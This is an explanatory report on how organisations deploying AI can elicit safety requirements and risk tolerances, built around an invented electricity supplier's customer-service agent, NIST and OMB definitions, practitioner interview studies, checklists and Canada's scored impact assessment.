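# Eliciting safety requirements and risk tolerances from organisations that deploy AI systems

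## Why deployers have to be asked

In engineering and risk management, elicitation means drawing out needs, limits and fears that people have but have not written down. For an AI system, it means finding out from the organisation that will use it what the system must do, what it must never do, and how much risk the organisation will accept if the system falls short. Practitioners use checklists, questionnaires, interviews and group sessions, aiming for statements that an engineer can build to and test. Software teams have long interviewed customers about requirements, and safety engineers have long asked plant operators what could go wrong. AI makes the job harder mainly because a single general-purpose model can be used in thousands of settings that its makers never see.

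A deployer is an organisation that uses an AI system in its own operations or offers it to its customers. A developer, called the provider in EU law, is the organisation that builds the model or system. A company can be both. Often, one firm trains a model, another builds a customer-service product on it, and a third offers that product to the public.

In a hypothetical example with illustrative figures, an electricity supplier uses an AI agent that handles 20,000 customer conversations a month and may refund a customer up to £200. In about 100 of these conversations, the customer mentions medical equipment at home, such as a ventilator or a dialysis machine. The supplier bought the agent from a developer that sells much the same product to shops and banks.

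### What each side knows

The developer knows how the model was trained, which tests it passed and failed, what controls a deployer can switch on, and when the next version will replace it. The supplier's staff know what customers write during a power cut, which of them cannot safely lose supply, and what financial losses, complaints or trouble with the regulator a mistake can cause.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a voluntary guide to managing AI risk, the AI Risk Management Framework. Its chapter on basic concepts, *Framing Risk* (2023), describes both sides of the gap. Developers often have no information about how customers may use their system, and deployers may not recognise that their particular use carries risks the developer never considered. The second point complicates the case for asking deployers, because they do not have a complete list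 of risks to hand over. The electricity supplier's managers know that some customers depend on ventilators and that the agent answers messages about power cuts, but possibly nobody has yet connected the two facts. An open question such as "what are your safety requirements?" will probably not prompt them to do so, so the method of asking matters.

Other difficulties that NIST lists also involve the deployer. Laboratory results may differ from what happens in operation, and the deployer runs the operation. A system that replaces human work needs a human baseline for comparison, and only the supplier can find out how often its call-centre staff refund the wrong amount or miss a remark about a dialysis machine. The people at risk may not be the system's users. For example, the account holder typing to the agent could be the daughter of the man on the ventilator. The developer also has to give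 the deployer information, since it may measure risk by methods that do not match the deployer's, or may not disclose its methods.

NIST holds that everyone involved shares responsibility for a trustworthy system, but who does what is still unsettled. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), which followed a May 2026 workshop with more than 400 participants, lists the division of responsibilities among model developers, deployers and users as future work. ("SI" stands for super intelligence, the Trump administration's term for AI, as MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* explains.) Meanwhile, bank supervisors in the United States have begun questioning deployers. The OCC (2026), which regulates national banks, wrote a framework for examiners who review how banks use AI, including in customer service. The framework starts with the system's defined purpose and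 permitted use, followed by risk classification, and covers vendors only later. A vendor can help a bank with the first two but cannot decide them.

### The basic terms

Six terms recur in this work. The illustrations come from the invented supplier.

| Term | Meaning | Illustration |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard | A state of the system or its surroundings that can lead to harm | The agent is treating a message about a power cut, from a home with a ventilator, as a billing complaint. |
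| Risk | The likelihood of a harmful event combined with its severity | Wrong refunds are fairly likely and cost at most £200 each; a missed ventilator is rare and could cost a life. |
| Safety requirement | A testable statement of what a system must or must not do to keep a hazard under control | The agent must pass every conversation that mentions medical equipment to a member of staff within two minutes. |
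| Residual risk | The risk that remains after safeguards are in place | Some customers will describe a ventilator in words that the agent does not recognise. |
| Risk appetite | The broad kinds and amount of risk an organisation is willing to take in pursuit of its aims | The supplier accepts small losses on refunds for the sake of quick service, and accepts very little risk to health. |
| Risk tolerance | The level of a particular risk that an organisation is ready to bear, stated for a given use | Wrong refunds may cost up to £5,000 a month. |

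NIST's glossary entry *Acceptable Risk* defines a risk as acceptable when the remaining risk falls within the organisation's risk appetite and tolerance. Somebody therefore has to state that appetite and tolerance before anyone can call a system safe enough.

One common method, which appears in NIST's *Identifying and Estimating Cybersecurity Risk for ERM* (2025), estimates exposure by multiplying likelihood by impact. (ERM is enterprise risk management, the handling of all an organisation's risks together.) This works well enough for refunds. If 1% of the supplier's conversations ended in a wrong refund of £50, the 200 wrong refunds would lose £10,000 a month, twice the tolerance in the table. For the ventilator, the developer might be able to estimate the likelihood, but it has no figure for the impact, and no test of the model will produce one.

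### Where authorities disagree about appetite and tolerance

In the same guidance, NIST treats appetite as direction from the most senior leaders and tolerance as the application of that direction to a particular part of the organisation. A tolerance is always more specific than the appetite and has to stay within it. In one of NIST's made-up examples, a global retailer's leaders want to minimise disruption to customer-facing websites, and the corresponding tolerance lets regional managers permit outages of up to four hours for no more than 5% of customers. In another, a university accepts the loss of up to 10% of its students' laptops, provided that it bars sensitive data from them. A tolerance can thus include a condition without which the number would be wrong.

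Published definitions differ on what a risk tolerance measures. NIST's glossary entry *risk tolerance* lists ten wordings from different publications. Several derive from ISO Guide 73, a vocabulary from the International Organization for Standardization, which defines tolerance as readiness to bear the risk that remains after treatment. Another comes from the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which defined it as the acceptable variance in performance relative to an objective. Another, written for manufacturers, defines it as the level of risk a firm will accept in pursuit of its strategic goals, which is nearly the same as the definition of risk appetite in NIST's glossary entry *Risk Appetite*.

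The ISO and OMB wordings lead to different questions for a manager. Under the ISO wording, the supplier would say whether it can bear the harm that remains once the handover to staff is working. Under OMB's, it would set a target, such as 99% of conversations handled correctly, and say how far below that the agent may fall. An agent that mishandled all 100 medical conversations in a month but got every other one right would score 99.5% and beat the target. A tolerance based on performance can therefore miss the worst hazard completely unless someone sets a separate objective for it.

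The British Government Finance Function's *Risk Appetite Guidance Note* (2021) distinguished appetite from tolerance differently. It included two positions under appetite: an optimal position, the level of risk with which an organisation aims to operate, and a tolerable position, the level with which it is willing to operate. Tolerance is therefore the outer limit of appetite, at any level of the organisation. The note also said that people often use the two words interchangeably.

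Neither the British note nor OMB's wording can now be relied on as current guidance. The web page for HM Treasury's *Orange Book*, the British government's main risk guidance, records that the note has been deleted as out of date. The tolerance definition that NIST quotes comes from an earlier version of an OMB circular. In March, OMB (2026) issued a revision that supersedes all earlier versions. In October, NIST's *Revision Now Available for Public Comment* (2026) announced a draft that takes account of the change, with comments due by 7 December.

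In elicitation, it is sensible to use "appetite" for the broad statement and "tolerance" for the acceptable level of a particular risk in a particular use, but to assume that respondents don't make this distinction. An interviewer who asks the supplier's operations director for a "risk tolerance" may get a slogan, a service target or a limit on losses. It is safer to ask how many wrong refunds a month would make the director switch off the agent.

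### NIST leaves the level to the organisation

Deployers cannot take a risk tolerance from NIST. Its AI Risk Management Framework helps organisations rank their risks but prescribes no tolerance, because the acceptable level of risk depends heavily on the context and the use. It also depends on law, industry norms and the organisation's own priorities and resources, and will probably change over time. Under the framework, organisations should follow any rules or guidelines on risk tolerance that already exist in their sector. Where none exist, they should define a "reasonable" tolerance themselves, then use the framework to manage risks against it.

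There are good reasons for this restraint. A loss of £10,000 a month might be negligible for a national supplier but ruin a small one, so a single figure for every use of AI would not make sense. However, NIST gives no test of what is reasonable, so an organisation that picks a lax figure can still claim to follow the framework. NIST does say that development and deployment should stop safely where the negative risk is unacceptable, and gives severe harm that is already occurring and catastrophic risk as examples. This limit is for extreme cases, and is of little help with a refund policy or an agent that overlooks one ventilator a year.

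NIST also concedes that organisations may struggle to use a framework like this in some settings until they have worked out how to set a tolerance for AI risks there. This concession is more important than its placing in the chapter suggests, because the framework takes risk tolerance as an input. An organisation that cannot specify its tolerance has nothing to compare its measurements with.

The more detailed advice that accompanies the framework is similar. In *Framing the Risk Management Framework*, Fergusson (2023), then a fellow at the American privacy group EPIC, compiled NIST's suggested actions for the stage at which an organisation maps a system's context. Organisations are advised to determine what end users and the organisation itself require, describe the acceptable context of use, and identify a maximum tolerance above which they will not deploy the system or will retire it early.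 The suggested techniques for eliciting requirements include user stories (short descriptions of what a user wants to do and why), interviews and ethnography. The list does not explain how to turn a call-centre manager's unease about ventilators into a maximum tolerance.

NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* page states that version 1.0 is under revision. The new edition may give more detail, but NIST appears to have published no draft of it by early December 2026. NIST has issued a concept note for a profile on critical infrastructure and, in the summer, a draft method for evaluating AI systems. According to ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026), that method has organisations build assessments around their own testing objectives instead of relying on one-size-fits-all tests. Deployers therefore have to know their objectives to use this method too.

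### What the developer cannot answer

Suppose the electricity supplier leaves the whole matter to its developer. The developer can measure how reliably the agent detects the word "ventilator", and can make it more sensitive if more false alarms are acceptable. But it cannot say whether an insulin fridge, or an electric wheelchair that charges overnight, counts as medical equipment. Nor can it say whether catching nearly all of the 100 medical conversations would justify sending 1,000 conversations a month to staff, or who would take them at three in the morning. Someone must also decide what the agent may tell a frightened customer about when the power will return, and whether it is worse to pay £200 to someone who is not owed it or to refuse it to someone in arrears who is. The supplier needs to establish how many wrong refunds and missed ventilators are too many, and who has the authority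 to set those limits. If the developer chose cautious default settings without asking anyone, it would be answering all these questions for the supplier without knowing the customers or bearing most of the consequences.

Getting answers from the supplier takes several steps, and their order matters. The supplier first has to choose who will answer, because the finance director and the night-shift supervisor have different knowledge and concerns. Someone then has to question them, using a checklist, questionnaire or structured dialogue. Engineers and managers turn the answers into testable requirements, and people with the authority to accept risk set and record the tolerances. Some of the desired behaviour will still be unspecified, so the supplier needs a way to operate safely despite the gaps. Steps may also have to be repeated. When safeguards cannot bring a risk within tolerance at a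 reasonable cost, NIST has the system's owners return to the managers above them, who may revise the tolerance, demand stronger safeguards or give up that use of the system.

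## Choosing who answers, and whose risks get left out

No single employee of the electricity supplier could list all the hazards of its AI agent. The head of customer service, who asked for the agent and is responsible for its results, knows what it is for, what it saves and what a month's delay would cost. They know enough to define the agent's purpose and permitted uses, but someone in that job may not have read a customer's message for years.

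Call-centre staff read customers' messages every day. They know how people write during a power cut and which official procedures everybody ignores, but they usually can't say what losses the company could bear or what the law requires. Risk and legal officers can, and they also know how the company has rated comparable risks, but they learn about the agent mostly from other people's documents, so they will probably miss hazards those documents omit. Security staff can easily imagine a thief exploiting an agent that pays out up to £200, but have less practice imagining an honest customer who misunderstands it. Customers and their families know what happens at home when the power fails, but little about how the agent works or what the supplier can spend on it.

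Many people who know about a risk have no authority to accept it. Within the risk appetite set by senior leaders, the head of customer service could accept wrong refunds of up to £5,000 a month, but a risk to life should go to a director who answers to the board. Legal and security officers may be able to block a launch, but they don't run the agent and should not accept its risks for those who do. A useful check is whether the person accepting a risk could switch the agent off and would have to explain any harm afterwards. Even so, the director who accepts the risk of a missed ventilator is not personally exposed to it, and the man on the ventilator has no say unless somebody asks him.

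### What the builders of agents worry about

Most of the research on respondents is about people who build AI systems. *The Perils of Agency* (Lee, He and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 35 IBM developers from different product teams, all of whom had worked on the risks of AI agents they were building for users. The most common fields were customer support and information technology, with seven developers each.

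Before the interview, each developer filled in a questionnaire. They described their product and chose the three principles that concerned them most from a list of eight, which included privacy and security, fairness, accountability, and human, social and environmental wellbeing. They then rated how relevant each risk listed under those three principles was. The researchers drew five risks at random from those rated relevant, and in the interview the developer ranked them and explained the order. Finally, the developer drew a bow-tie diagram of one risk that the team had tried to reduce, showing its causes, its consequences and the controls on each.

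| What the developers discussed | Number who raised each theme, out of 35 |
|---|---|
| Risks of their agents | Inaccurate output 19; actions that nobody can explain or trace 16; leaks of company or personal data 14; attacks on connected tools and data 10; breaches of the agent's own rules 8; results that nobody can reproduce 8; unclear responsibility 8; errors that build up 7; delays that build up 4; unauthorised use 3 |
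| Consequences that made a risk important | Poor task performance 14; loss of users' trust or patience 13; failures in live use 12; breaches of regulation 11; conflict with clients' concerns or business goals 9 |
| Obstacles to reducing a risk | Engineering cost 22; limited ownership of the risk 15; a less capable agent 12; competing business priorities 10; lack of time 9; running costs 6; other teams' different priorities 6 |

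Lee and colleagues conclude that developers put risks to the product and the business ahead of wider harms such as lost privacy and jobs. They contrast this with a survey of about 10,000 people in ten countries, in which jobs and privacy were among the main worries about AI.

The finding on privacy needs qualifying, because 14 developers did raise leaks of company or personal data. They seem to have thought of a loss of privacy more as a security failure that would upset clients than as something that happens to users when an agent needs access to their records. The finding on jobs partly reflects the questionnaire, because developers who did not choose the wellbeing principle never had job loss among the five risks they ranked. Of those who did choose it, one building a customer-support agent ranked jobs fourth and the environment fifth, and another working on a healthcare agent ranked the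 effect on human agency first. The counts are of how many people raised each theme, and cannot be read as an overall ranking because each developer ranked a different set of five risks.

The rankings combine how severe a risk is with how prepared developers feel to handle it. Developers tended to rank a risk lower if they trusted their safeguards or thought it would be easy to fix, and higher if nobody knew how to fix it. If the supplier's managers did the same, they might rank the missed ventilator near the bottom because the handover to staff "already deals with it". It would be better to ask separately how bad the harm would be and how well the safeguards work.

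These builders all worked at one company, and their experience with risk probably made them more aware of it than most. Yet 15 of them described risks they didn't see as theirs to deal with. One, whose agent answered questions about credit cards, said that mistakes were intolerable because regulations applied, but assumed somebody else was responsible for regulatory matters, calling them "not really my concern".

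### Requirements that nobody asks for

If no respondent raises a concern, developers may not add it themselves. For *Practitioner Insights on Fairness Requirements in the AI Development Life Cycle*, Boufaied, Nguyen and De Souza Santos (2025) interviewed 26 people who had worked on AI projects across 23 countries, most of them engineers, researchers or data scientists. The interviews included 15 open questions about fairness, meaning that a system does not discriminate against people because of race, gender, social status and the like. The invitations did not mention fairness, to avoid attracting only people who already cared about it.

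When fairness competed with performance, usability or deadlines, 16 of the 26 participants left it out of the decision, six treated it as negotiable and four treated it as a core value. Sixteen also put product features ahead of fairness. Ten said their organisations had no official record of fairness requirements, and only four described managers helping to interpret them. A data science manager said fairness would lose priority unless someone framed it as a product requirement. A software developer had faced no trade-off because nobody had required fairness.

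The choice of respondents within a deployer matters because staff in different roles notice different problems. Suppose that the supplier's AI agent refuses refunds more often to customers who write poor English. A call-centre worker might notice, but the head of customer service would see only the average refund rate. If the supplier asks only the head of customer service, the developer will probably never receive a requirement about this.

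Respondents may also use the same word to mean different things. Several people in the study initially confused fairness with accuracy, and one said that a model trained on Covid-19 data was fair if its accuracy exceeded 80%. The interviewers had to define fairness and give an example before that person's answers became useful.

Boufaied and colleagues found no meaningful differences between junior and senior participants. This is weak evidence that seniority doesn't matter, since only six of the 26 participants had six or more years of experience. They also interviewed people individually, and rank may matter more when colleagues are listening.

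### Who speaks when the manager is present

In *Power and Play*, Widder, Dabbish and colleagues (2024) studied what they call "license to critique", the freedom people feel to raise ethical criticism in front of their team. They recruited 16 people in four existing teams. Three of the teams came from two companies and one from an activist group. Each team played a card game for an hour and a half, in which players combine a technology, such as autonomous food delivery, with a type of user or an unexpected event, and discuss what could go wrong. They then interviewed 15 of the 16 individually, for 34 minutes on average, about how the game differed from discussions at work.

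The study reports no counts per theme, but it gives specific examples. One participant had talked during the game about surveillance software on company laptops, and said she would not have done so with managers in the room. Another, who was not an engineer, tended to assume she was wrong when an engineer with 20 years at the company disagreed with her. A third noticed that a young new colleague hardly spoke. One woman had been told she was too negative, and was saving her disagreements for the subjects she felt most strongly about.

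People also held back concerns they thought were out of "scope". These were about unlikely events, harms beyond the product, and problems without a technical fix. An interviewer could easily encourage the same habit by opening with "let's keep this to the refund process".

People do not always hold back when their manager is present. One team of three played with its manager, and its members reported no censoring. But they had done formal ethics work together and saw one another as peers, which may not be true of staff in a call centre.

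On a team that worked on AI for factories, a card reading "random crashes" prompted one man to mention that he had once worked on a robot that killed its operator. The team often discussed safety, but he had never told these colleagues about what was probably the most relevant experience any of them had.

Participants spoke freely partly because the game had no consequences for their own products. One said that people became defensive as soon as the discussion turned to their own projects, so the supplier should not rely on a game alone. The interviews suggest questioning junior staff separately, before they hear their managers' views, and passing on their answers without names. Widder and colleagues did not test this, but it would take little effort.

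### Risks to the firm and risks to everyone else

Asking an organisation "what are your risks?" invites it to describe risks to itself. Accountants distinguish between financial materiality, which covers risks that matter to investors, and impact materiality, which covers harm to other people even if it never costs the company anything. A missed ventilator would matter in both senses, because a death would probably bring lawsuits and a regulator's investigation. But if the agent asks for so many documents that a poor customer gives up on a £40 refund, the customer loses out while the supplier saves £40.

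Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Risks Count?*, compared AI incidents with the risks that companies disclose to the US Securities and Exchange Commission, sorting both into the same 24 types. Of the 1,901 incidents for which they had the company's filings from before and after the event, half were of a type that the company disclosed neither before nor afterwards. The filings covered the relevant type of risk for 67% of system failures, such as errors and security breaches, but for only 2% of harms to society, such as damage to the information ecosystem or democratic processes. If any mention of any AI harm had counted as disclosure, the companies would still have missed 26% of incidents.

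US law requires companies to disclose risks that a reasonable investor would consider important, so an omission from a filing does not prove that managers were unaware of the harm. The figures show which harms are left out when companies are asked about risks to the company, and a deployer's own risk questionnaire could easily have the same flaw. Most of the people harmed are not investors. *AI Harmonics* (2025), which sorts AI incidents by who suffered, counts 22 incidents of physical harm to vulnerable groups, 14 of physical harm to users, and hardly any of any kind of harm to investors.

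People may name different harms depending on whom they are asked to consider. In a hiring exercise in *ECHO* (2025), a framework for anticipating harms from AI, participants considered what would happen if the system's data represented people badly. The most common answer was lost opportunity for an individual applicant (58%) and for the company (68%), but stereotyping for applicants as a group (47%). The supplier could therefore ask each respondent separately about harm to the account holder, other people in the home, staff and the company.

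Incentives also distort the answers. The head of customer service may have promised savings by the spring, and will look bad if the agent launches late. Kallina, Bohné and Singh (2025), in *Stakeholder Participation for Responsible AI Development*, surveyed 130 AI practitioners and interviewed ten. One interviewee had identified serious risks to a vulnerable group, but said that management cared only about possible damage to the company's reputation, and described pressure to produce the answers managers wanted. People with a stake in the product often choose whom to consult, too. In the survey, 44% said that the development team decided whom to involve, 35% named senior executives, 35% the legal team, and only 14% someone responsible for ethics.

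None of these studies compared risk ratings from people who gain from a launch with those from people who do not, so the size of this bias is unknown. It would still be sensible for the supplier to ask someone with no stake in the launch date to rate the same hazards independently, and to discuss any large differences.

### Whether to ask the people affected

Two arguments for asking customers and their families are that they know things nobody at the company knows, and that they bear the harm and so deserve some influence over it. Both arguments are common in official guidance. Kallina and colleagues reviewed 56 documents from 29 organisations outside the private sector. Of these organisations, 22 expected wider involvement to help anticipate risks, and 26 wanted it to rebalance decision-making power. These counts show why organisations recommend involvement, but do not measure how well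 it works.

Companies seldom follow the advice to involve the people their systems affect. In the survey, 28% of practitioners said their system affected the general public, but only 4% involved the public in its development. For affected people who were not users, the figures were 32% and 11%. Practitioners who expected their system to affect a group were not significantly more likely to involve it. Most respondents came from a paid research platform, so the exact percentages may not hold across the industry, but the gaps are large.

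Some employees are also left out. *Investigating Practices and Opportunities for Cross-functional Collaboration around AI Fairness* (Deng, Yildirim and colleagues, 2023) cites earlier research in which AI teams treated fairness as a technical matter and often excluded colleagues with legal, policy or domain knowledge, or with personal experience of the problem.

The practical objections are that consultation takes time and money, and that the few people who agree to take part will not represent the rest. In earlier interviews that Kallina and colleagues discuss, companies were reluctant to spend resources on public participation. For the supplier, though, the expense could be modest, since it might need only about two days to talk to six families who depend on medical equipment, perhaps through a patients' group. Waiting may be more expensive, because large changes are difficult after the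 main decisions have been made. In the survey, the usual ways of involving outsiders were testing prototypes (42%) and testing usability (41%), which tend to happen after that point.

Another way to save money is to attach the new questions to work the company already has to do. Deng and colleagues, who studied 23 practitioners from 17 companies, found people adding fairness questions to existing privacy assessments. The practitioners worried that this could compromise the purpose of the work. A privacy form is also poorly suited to questions about ventilators, though using one may still be better than not asking.

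A few interviews can be enough to find hazards, because the supplier needs only one person who knows about a hazard, however untypical that person may be. The small sample matters much more when the supplier uses the interviews to set tolerances. Six families can't settle how many false alarms are worth tolerating to catch one more ventilator, or speak for customers who never join a patients' group.

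Critics could add that lay people don't know enough about AI to foresee what it might do, and there is some evidence that they need help. In *Telling Speculative Stories to Help Humans Imagine the Harms of Healthcare AI* (2025), 79% of the control group's answers were about harm to health, loss of a service or loss of privacy. Participants who discussed stories about the technology named a much wider range of harms. The researchers measured the spread of answers over 17 types of harm by Shannon entropy, which is zero if everyone names the same type and about 4.1 if all types are equally common. It was 2.3 for the control group, 2.9 for people who had stories without the discussion, and 3.7 for those who had both. A wider range isn't necessarily more accurate, so someone who understands the agent still has to check which of the harms it could cause.

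On balance, the supplier should talk to families before letting the agent handle messages about power cuts. Complaint records and a few calls to advice charities would probably be enough for ordinary billing questions.

### A respondent list for the electricity supplier

The list below is invented, like the rest of the example. It assumes that no two respondents think of the same hazard, whereas real answers would overlap.

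| Respondent | Hazard that only this person names | Why the others miss it |
|---|---|---|
| Head of customer service | New prices have taken effect and the agent is still quoting the old ones. | Other staff do not see the calendar of price changes. |
| Operations director | During a storm, call-centre staff are on emergency duties and nobody is reading the agent's handovers. | Few people have read the emergency plan. |
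| Night-shift supervisor | One person is on duty and five urgent handovers are waiting. | Managers see daily averages. |
| New call-centre worker | A customer is writing about "Dad's breathing machine" and the agent is treating it as a billing complaint. | Official forms use the word "ventilator". |
| Risk officer | One household is collecting its fifth refund, because the £200 limit applies to each conversation separately. | Each refund looks normal by itself. |
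| Legal officer | The developer's staff have access to chat logs that describe customers' illnesses. | Nobody else has read the contract closely. |
| Security officer | A thief has taken over a customer's account and is redirecting refunds. | The project team tests the agent with honest customers in mind. |
| Daughter of a man on a ventilator | The agent is telling the family to wait for an update while the ventilator's battery has 40 minutes left. | Nobody at the supplier knows how long the battery lasts. |
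| Adviser at a debt charity | The agent is demanding so many documents that customers abandon refunds they are owed. | These customers rarely complain, and the supplier saves money. |

Only the first two people on the list can accept a risk for the supplier. The head of customer service can accept small financial losses and the operations director can accept risks to health, within the risk appetite set by the board. Neither would have thought of the breathing machine or the battery. The operations director also has to deal with the night-shift supervisor's answer, because one person with five urgent handovers cannot meet the requirement to receive every medical conversation within two minutes. The director can pay for a second person at night, stop the agent from handling power cuts during those hours, or, after hearing from the daughter how long the battery lasts, accept a longer wait.

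## Checklists and questionnaires

The electricity supplier could put its questions to all nine respondents in writing. This usually takes the least effort. Everyone also sees the same wording, the answers are on file, and the night-shift supervisor can reply without a manager in the room. But whoever writes the form already needs some idea of the hazards. Someone who has never wondered how long a ventilator's battery lasts won't include a question about it.

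Written forms differ mainly in what happens to the answers. On a checklist, a single "yes" can send a system for closer scrutiny. In a scored questionnaire, each answer carries points, and the total determines the system's level, which has its own safeguards. A question bank is a large stock of questions from which an organisation picks a few for each person. Other questionnaires let people write requirements in their own words.

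### Seven questions and no score

The National AI Centre's *AI screening questions* (2026) is a very short checklist from the Australian government, with seven yes/no questions that an organisation answers before it writes a business case or commits any money. If any answer is "yes", the people proposing the system should consult senior leaders or a governance committee before they plan in detail. Otherwise, they follow the organisation's normal procedures. The answers carry no scores or automatic outcomes, and the Centre says that screening does not replace a full risk assessment. Its example of a system that needs attention, an AI that decides customer complaints and handles refunds, is close to the supplier's agent. A chatbot that takes restaurant bookings generally needs less attention.

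The table below shows how the supplier's head of customer service might fill in the form. The answers are invented, and the questions are shortened from the original.

| Question | Answer and reason | What the answer misses |
|---|---|---|
| Does the system handle personal, sensitive or confidential information? | Yes. It reads customers' accounts. | The chat logs describe illnesses, and the developer's staff can read them. |
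| Does it deal directly with users, with much freedom and little human oversight? | Yes. It writes its own replies. | Some replies tell frightened people when the power will return. |
| Does it act autonomously at scale, or would people struggle to intervene? | Yes. It handles 20,000 conversations a month and pays refunds by itself. | The £200 limit applies to each conversation, so one household can collect several refunds. |
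| Does it affect people in vulnerable circumstances? | No. It treats all customers alike. | About 100 conversations a month mention medical equipment. |
| Does it operate in a regulated area or have legal effects? | Yes. Energy supply is regulated. | Nobody has checked which rules protect customers who depend on medical equipment. |
| Would harm from a wrong decision be hard to contest, reverse or redress? | No. Staff can correct a wrong refund. | Nobody can reverse a death, and customers who give up on a refund rarely complain. |
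| Does it serve many purposes, or could people easily adapt it? | Yes. It uses a general-purpose language model. | During a power cut, customers treat it as an emergency line. |

Since one "yes" is enough, the agent still goes to the committee despite the two wrong answers. But the questions about vulnerable people and irreversible harm were the most likely to prompt a mention of the ventilator, and the form the committee reads now records that neither applies.

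The checklist leads fairly directly to only one of the nine hazards that the supplier's respondents named, which is the developer's access to chat logs. Other questions cover relevant subjects, but a "yes" to "would people struggle to intervene?" does not reveal that one person is on duty at night with five urgent handovers waiting. These gaps matter little in a screening tool, which is meant to decide which systems need closer examination, unless the supplier files the form as its account of what could go wrong.

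The checklist may also flag too many systems to be of much use for screening. Its examples of a "yes" include handling customers' personal data and using a general-purpose language model. A restaurant chatbot that takes a name and phone number would meet the first, so read literally, the checklist flags even the Centre's low-risk example. In practice the committee has to use its judgement, which the guidance allows, since a "yes" means only that more oversight *may* be needed.

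Organisations can adjust the questions, and the Centre suggests that healthcare organisations add some about health. The supplier could add the question "Could anyone come to physical harm if the agent misunderstood a message or answered late?" The head of customer service would find it harder to answer "no" to that. A second column headed "How do you know?" would also help, because "it treats all customers alike" is a weak answer.

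### Do checklists become box-ticking?

A manager who can tick seven boxes in five minutes may feel that the work is done, a worry AI teams had before language-model agents existed. In *Co-Designing Checklists to Understand Organizational Challenges and Opportunities around Fairness in AI*, Madaio, Stark and colleagues (2020) worked with 48 practitioners from 12 technology companies. They held 14 interviews and then 27 workshops, where participants suggested changes to a draft fairness checklist and used coloured dots to mark items that would be easy or hard to carry out.

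Most participants liked the idea of a checklist. In their companies, fairness problems tended to come up only if somebody cared enough to raise them, and that person risked being seen as a nuisance. An official checklist gives them a reason to speak. One designer wanted everybody to have a "big red button" to press without being labelled a troublemaker. This could help people like the quiet new colleague in the card-game study.

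Several participants had doubts about checklists. One recalled that people who completed security checklists wrongly believed their products were secure. Another said that teams would game any item with a numerical target, so Madaio and colleagues left out thresholds. In a typical item, the team scrutinises the system's purpose for harms to different groups of people and weighs those harms against the benefits. Madaio and colleagues compared this approach with structural engineering, where a checklist is mostly used not as a memory aid for known steps, as a pilot's is, but to confirm that the right people have met and discussed the risks, many of which nobody can list in advance.

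Madaio and colleagues recount that aircraft manufacturers often wrote pilots' checklists, and airlines seldom adapted them to how their own crews worked. Pilots skipped items that seemed redundant or ran several together, and so missed critical actions. A supplier that fills in its developer's standard form is in much the same position as those airlines. *Tinker, Tailor, Configure, Customize*, a follow-up by Madaio, Chen and colleagues on how practitioners adapt a fairness checklist, describes the general problem that resources designed for every use may not be specific enough for any particular one.

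The 2020 study shows what practitioners wanted from a checklist, but it did not measure whether using one made any product fairer. The researchers left that question to later pilot studies.

Research publishing may offer the best analogous evidence of how people fill in compulsory forms. Authors who submit papers to EMNLP, a large conference on language technology, complete a responsible-research checklist of 23 questions. Five are "parent" questions, such as whether the authors used human annotators, and 18 are sub-questions, such as how they recruited and paid those annotators. *Is the ACL Responsible NLP Checklist a Box-Ticking Exercise?* (Jinnath and Zhao, 2026) analysed the 73,922 checklist answers from 3,214 papers accepted in 2025.

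Jinnath and Zhao report that 53% of authors dismissed the potential risks of their work. In the conference's main track, authors had to explain 2,074 of their "no" answers. They left 213 of these explanations (10%) empty and wrote ten words or fewer in another 721. Jinnath and Zhao count both groups as failures, about 45% of the total. That is probably too harsh, since they judged quality by length and a short explanation can be good, but the empty ones are harder to excuse.

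Some forms also contradicted themselves. In 281 of the 1,809 main-track papers, or 15.5%, the authors answered "no" to a parent question and "yes" to one of its sub-questions, for example by denying that they had used any datasets or software and then confirming that they had documented them. (The abstract gives a lower rate, 6% of all checklists.)

These authors were not deploying anything, and many of their papers may have carried little risk. But a researcher who wants to publish and a manager who wants to launch have similar reasons to get through a form quickly. Jinnath and Zhao cite an earlier analysis of 10,405 conference submissions, in which papers with more "yes" answers were accepted more often and some authors gave the same answer to every question.

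The organisers of the EMNLP checklist also meant it to prompt reflection, so its results weaken defenders' argument that poor answers need not matter because a checklist's purpose is to start a discussion. It probably matters more whether anybody responds to the answers. A reviewer with many papers has little time to follow up on an empty box, whereas Madaio and colleagues' participants imagined teams going through the items together at points where work already paused. With little effort, the supplier could have someone outside the project read every "no" within a week and call the respondent for an example. Neither study compared forms with and without such a call, so its value is only a reasonable guess.

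### Canada's scored questionnaire

If the committee receives dozens of flagged systems, it needs a way to rank them. Canadian federal departments score theirs on points using the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, which they must complete for systems that automate administrative decisions. Anyone else may reuse the tool under an open licence. The version current in May 2026 has 65 questions about risk and 41 about safeguards.

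| Area | Questions | Maximum points |
|---|---|---|
| Project | 10 | 22 |
| System | 9 | 17 |
| Algorithm | 9 | 15 |
| Decision | 1 | 8 |
| Impact | 20 | 52 |
| Data | 16 | 55 |
| **Total risk points (raw impact score)** | **65** | **169** |
| Consultations | 4 | 10 |
| Other safeguards | 37 | 67 |
| **Total safeguard points (mitigation score)** | **41** | **77** |

The calculation has three steps. Call the raw impact score *R* and the mitigation score *M*.

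1. If *M* is below 80% of its maximum, which means below 61.6 points, the current score equals *R*.
2. If *M* is 80% or more, the current score is *R* minus 15%, or 0.85 × *R*.
3. The current score, as a percentage of 169, gives the level: Level I (little or no impact) up to 25%, Level II (moderate) from 26% to 50%, Level III (high) from 51% to 75%, and Level IV (very high) from 76%.

Suppose a project has a raw score of 90. With 61 safeguard points it gets no deduction, so its score is 53% and it falls in Level III. With 62, the score drops to 76.5, or 45%, and the project moves to Level II. Because the deduction is always 15%, safeguards can lower a project by at most one level.

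The level determines which further measures a government directive requires, including the type of peer review and how much humans must be involved in decisions. Carrying out those measures does not lower the level. A department can change the level only by completing a new assessment.

Adding points together can dilute one very serious harm. The "impact" area, which includes effects on rights, health and income and whether a decision can be reversed, carries at most 52 of the 169 points, slightly fewer than the questions about data. A system with the worst possible answers on impact and no points anywhere else would score 31%, which is Level II, "moderate", though no real system would score zero on everything else. If the supplier used this form, points for the possible death of a customer would be added to the same total as points for where the agent's data comes from.

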